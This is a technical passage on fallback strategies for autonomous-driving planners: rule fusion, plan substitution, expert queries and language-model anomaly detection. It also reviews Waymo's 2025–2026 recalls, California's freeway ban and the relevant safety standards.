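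Both planners score the same set of candidate plans. The rule planner has seven rules in order of importance: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near the route and stay aligned with it. It converts each plan's compliance R_k into a share of a fixed number of imaginary observations, N_rule:

β_k = N_rule · exp(R_k/ζ) / (exp(R₁/ζ) + … + exp(R_K/ζ))

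The constant ζ sets how strongly the rule planner prefers the best plans. The learned planner contributes evidence for each plan:

n_k = N · p(z_k)

Here N is the size of the training set and p(z_k) is the density that a normalising flow assigns to the latent representation of the scene and plan together. The vehicle follows the plan with the highest total, β_k + n_k. Suppose N_rule is 100, and the rules favour a slow turn while human drivers usually turn faster:

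| Plan | From the rules | Evidence, familiar scene | Total | Evidence, unfamiliar scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the usual speed | 20 | 900 | 920 | 9 | 29 |
| Turn slowly | 80 | 100 | 180 | 1 | 81 |

The learned planner weights the faster turn over the alternative by nine to one in both scenes. In the unfamiliar scene, it has so little evidence that the rules determine the choice.

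The team trained the learned planner on nuPlan recordings from one city and tested it in another. The two cities, Boston and Singapore, differ in road layout, traffic density and which side of the road people drive on. The table shows, for the new city, the share of three-second plans that led to a collision or left the road, and the average displacement error (ADE).

| Training and test cities | Planner | Collisions | Off the road | ADE |
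|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Learned | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.76 m |
| | Rules | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.96 m |
| Singapore to Boston | Learned | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.57 m |
| | Rules | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.85 m |

RuleFuser had the fewest collisions in both tests, though in Singapore it was barely better than the rules alone. It also gave a better trade-off between safety and imitation than mixing the two planners in fixed proportions, which suggests that measuring familiarity helps. That measure, the planner's total evidence, fell by two thirds when the Boston planner was tested in Singapore, but by only a fifth when the Singapore planner was tested in Boston. If a density model mistakes an unfamiliar scene for a familiar one, the rules gain no influence.

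The rule planner is also not always safer than the learned one. In Boston it had more collisions, even when the learned planner was new to the city. Patrikar and colleagues traced the problem to the rule planner's assumption that other vehicles keep a constant speed. When a car behind was accelerating, the rule planner sometimes moved its vehicle off too slowly, and the car behind hit it. The test replayed recorded traffic, so the car behind could not brake as a real driver often would. Only a closed-loop test would show how many of these collisions would really happen, and the team has not yet run one.

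None of the seven rules covers a police officer's signals. If an officer were waving traffic through a red light, a shift towards the rules would therefore keep the vehicle waiting. This is usually a mild error, but it could be serious if the officer is clearing the junction for an ambulance.

### Substituting the nearest acceptable plan

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a fixed set of checks after a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The checks do not measure novelty. They reject a plan for any of three reasons:

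- The vehicle could not carry it out within set limits on acceleration, steering and similar quantities.
- It breaks a traffic rule by running a red light or stop sign, ignoring right of way or leaving the drivable surface.
- It overlaps with the predicted position of another road user, or comes too close.

If a plan τ fails the checks, a separate program generates candidates τ₁, τ₂, … that follow the lane. Some keep a steady speed, some keep a distance from the car ahead and some make an emergency stop. The system discards any candidates that fail the same checks. To keep as much of the learned behaviour as the checks allow, it then chooses the candidate closest to the original plan, as measured by ‖τ − τ_i‖.

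In closed-loop simulation, this changed the number of events per 1,000 miles as follows:

| Event | Planner alone | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

"Passiveness" means that the vehicle was behind the recorded human driver's position and more than 5 m/s slower. The researchers accept the 29.5% increase in passiveness in exchange for fewer collisions. The fallback kept most safety metrics close to zero even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which performed much worse without it.

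The team then tested the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback controlled the vehicle for about 7.9% of the driving time. Truly new situations are far too rare to be the main reason. In simulation, the fallback most often took over because of ordinary errors, such as cutting corners or misjudging the length of a bus. The road test shows that the combination can handle city traffic, but it was too short to confirm the collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a vehicle would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without one.

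Substitution works only if the checks have correct information about the scene. In one simulated failure, every check passed until an oncoming car suddenly changed speed. By then the planner had brought the vehicle close to the dividing line, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. A newly closed lane could cause a worse failure. If the map and the perception system both show the lane as open, the plan to enter it passes all three checks, so the fallback does not replace it.

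Hodge and colleagues describe a related design that computes which states the system could reach over a short period and hands control to a safety controller if any of them are unsafe, without waiting for a plan to fail a rule. This can give guarantees over that period, but it too depends on knowing which states are unsafe.

### Asking a person

AdaRIP is a version of robust imitative planning, the ensemble method described earlier, in which the vehicle can request a plan from an expert. When the variance of its own plan's score across the ensemble exceeds a threshold, the vehicle follows the expert's plan instead. It also saves the scene with the expert's plan and uses them to update the models, so that their scores are less likely to differ in similar scenes later. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation data to give a chosen rate of missed problems.

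On the simulated tasks where the original method had done worst, the success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. But the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond immediately. A person needs time to look at the scene, so the vehicle needs another fallback while it waits. Filos and colleagues also warn that the method can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones and that it needs many demonstrations. Changing the models during a drive also means that nobody has tested the changed planner before it controls the car.

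A remote assistant can give advice, such as whether a road is closed, in less time than a complete plan would take. The vehicle still does the driving, so a connection delay does not affect its steering. Remote advice works best when the vehicle can wait safely and few other vehicles need help at the same time.

### Letting a language model reason about the scene

A language model can combine general knowledge about the world with a description of the scene, which could help when the driving data contain no similar case. It may recognise that traffic lights on the back of a lorry are cargo, for example. The difficulty is that it may take several seconds to answer. AESOP, a method from Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deals with the delay in three stages:

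1. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a vector, and a detector compares it with the vectors of earlier, ordinary scenes.
2. If the scene is unlike all of them, a larger model decides whether it is harmless or which of several recovery plans to use.
3. While the larger model works, the vehicle moves in a way that keeps all of those recovery plans possible.

For the third stage, the controller computes the recovery plans together and requires their first K steps to be identical, where K steps cover the longest time the model may take. Suppose a lay-by begins 40 metres ahead and the model needs three seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would pass the entrance before the model finished. If it slows to 30 km/h at once, it covers only 25 metres in that time and can still turn in. In tests with a simulated delivery drone, the controller also slowed the drone, without a separate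 rule for doing so.

The team tested AESOP in 500 simulated drone flights, giving the language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer. In every flight, the drone reached the recovery area that the model chose. A controller that kept recovery plans but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a recovery plan only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. The gain came from planning for the delay rather than from a better detector, which supports the argument for judging the whole system.

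The researchers also prove that at least one recovery plan always remains available if one exists at the start. The proof assumes that the controller can predict the vehicle's motion, that the language model's answer arrives in time and that the vehicle can remain safely in every recovery area. It does not cover whether the model chooses well. A drone can hover or land in an empty field, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway may have no safe recovery area within reach, and other drivers can block one that was free a second earlier.

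The time limit was optimistic for the hardware tests. On a real drone's computer, queries took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres during the first delay and 524 metres during the second. In a test on unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning identified 89% of the situations that required intervention and intervened needlessly in 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered immediately, it identified only 65% of the situations that required intervention. Newer models are more capable, but a developer would still have to measure their delay and errors on driving scenes.

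For road vehicles, Sinha and colleagues tested only the detection stage. In the CARLA simulator, the best text-based detector, given a correct list of the objects in view, caught 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector based on camera images caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. But when the image-based detector's set of ordinary scenes came only from other routes, its false-alarm rate rose to 57% because it flagged unfamiliar roadsides that didn't affect the driving.

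### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

Another way to deal with a slow model is to run it during normal operation, before anything goes wrong. FORTRESS, from *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), uses large models this way. A model that processes images and text finds places that match a general strategy, such as "vacant road shoulders", and a language model lists types of danger, such as being near a person or high temperatures.

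For each type of danger, the system compares the description of a place with a description of the danger and with descriptions of safe scenes. A place counts as hazardous if its description is more similar to that of the danger than nearly all the safe scenes' descriptions are. This method can detect dangerous combinations of familiar things. In one example, a ladder and a person were each harmless to a walking robot, but a person on a ladder was a hazard because the robot might cause a fall.

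After an alarm, the planner looks for a path τ to one of the prepared places that minimises the worst hazard along the way:

min over τ of [ max over hazards h and positions x on τ of θ_h(x) ]

The value θ_h(x) is positive where hazard h makes position x unsafe, so a path is acceptable only if the result is zero or less. If no path is acceptable, the system tries the next place or strategy.

On a drone, the steps before the alarm were finding possible landing places, which took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers, which took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model. After the alarm, checking for hazards took 0.01 seconds and planning took 1.3 seconds on average. On made-up descriptions of driving scenes, the best version of the hazard check correctly classified 83% of the dangerous scenes and 98% of the safe ones. Results were less consistent on data from the walking robot, where balanced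 accuracy (the average of those two rates) ranged from 66% to 90% depending on which model produced the vectors.

Ganai and colleagues tested complete fallback plans only on drones landing on roofs. A car at 100 km/h travels about 160 metres in the 5.8 seconds the method takes to find a stopping place, so it would need to look well ahead and keep replacing places it had passed. The method also assumes that its destinations do not move, so it cannot yet plan a merge into moving traffic, which a car often has to make before reaching the hard shoulder.

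### Stopping

Stopping as a last resort keeps the car from driving into anything, but it can still lead to harm, depending on where the car stops. Suppose an alarm means a 10% chance that driving on slowly will cause a collision with a harm of 100 units, so the expected harm is 10. The car should stop if it is on a quiet street where stopping has an expected harm of 1, but drive on slowly if it is in a live motorway lane where stopping has an expected harm of 30. On a railway crossing with a train approaching, stopping may be the worst choice, even if the alarm is almost certainly correct.

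A single alarm threshold for stopping therefore cannot suit every place. A developer could require stronger evidence before the car stops in a motorway lane than on a quiet street. It is usually even better to plan where the car will stop. On a railway crossing, the car should clear the tracks before stopping. Before entering the crossing, it should check that there is enough room on the other side, because it cannot wait safely once it has entered. AESOP similarly requires every recovery plan to end in a safe area.

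The vehicle also has to decide when a stop is over. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its vehicles sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In the filing, Waymo also mentions features meant to keep its vehicles from blocking priority vehicles. This aim can conflict with waiting for a school bus, since a car that readily clears the way for a fire engine may also move off too early behind a bus.

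### Driving on into closed lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls are the clearest public examples of vehicles continuing to drive when they should not have. The June recall covered 3,871 driving systems, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that six of the incidents behind it happened in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. According to the article, in some cases the system failed to detect the closure signs, and in others it prioritized avoiding other hazards.

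Better detection would help a vehicle that misses a sign, but not one that registers the sign and enters the closed area to avoid something else. That vehicle needs a better way to weigh the two dangers. A fallback that moves a car away from one hazard can cause this second kind of error.

From June 16, Waymo updated the software to avoid entering construction zones and to detect when a vehicle was already in one, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). On November 5, three robotaxis still entered an active closure on US Route 101, a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another robotaxi tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove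 onto the shoulder. Overtaking slow vehicles is among the most common manoeuvres in human freeway driving, so a check that did not account for the purpose of the police cars might well have accepted the plan to pass them.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to Waymo's repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

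Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that the first concerned eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had no final software fix by the end of the month, so the remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways. The second recall concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that problem before it filed the recall.

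These records show what the vehicles did, but rarely whether a novelty detector was running. When a car drove past the cones, the detector may have been absent, may have given the closed lanes an ordinary score, or may have raised an alarm that led to an ineffective fallback. The filings also omit how many closures the vehicles handled correctly, so we cannot calculate an error rate from them.

### Stopping when traffic needs to move

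The opposite error occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's vehicles were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that some waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

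Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. About 17 people can handle them if the requests are evenly spread. If every vehicle instead reaches a dark junction every five minutes and asks for help each time, the fleet needs 200 people. With only 17, the queue grows by about 11,000 requests in an hour.

Asking for confirmation may have been reasonable for each vehicle on its own, but the same unusual event affected many vehicles at once. A test with one car and an available assistant would not reveal this problem, so a test of the whole system has to include the fleet and its support staff. Vehicles also need a fallback for when nobody answers, such as proceeding cautiously by the four-way-stop rule or pulling over clear of the junction.

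### What rules and standards require

Standards for automated driving generally do not prescribe a particular novelty detector. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when no component has broken down, including those caused by the limits of sensors and learned software. Developers have to look for conditions in which the system could behave dangerously, reduce the risk from known ones, and show by testing and analysis that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. A runtime check can be part of that argument, but the standard leaves the choice to the developer.

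UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board, is more specific about what the system must do at its limits. It must recognise when it is about to leave its approved conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and brings the vehicle to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², so that the stop is predictable for the traffic behind.

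Ten seconds is a long time when a hazard appears suddenly. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time, so the system has to keep driving safely after it has asked for help. A robotaxi without a driver has nobody on board to ask, so it must be able to complete the manoeuvre by itself. UN bodies have also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that includes such vehicles.

Rules of this kind depend on the vehicle recognising that it has left its approved conditions. The DMV's freeway restriction can be enforced without a novelty detector, because a map shows which roads are freeways. But it also rules out the many freeway journeys that would have gone well, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will remain in place until Waymo corrects the problems. A restriction that excluded only closed lanes would rule out far fewer of those journeys, but a map may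 not show a lane closure that began an hour ago. The vehicle would have to recognise the closure itself, and Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly failed to do so.
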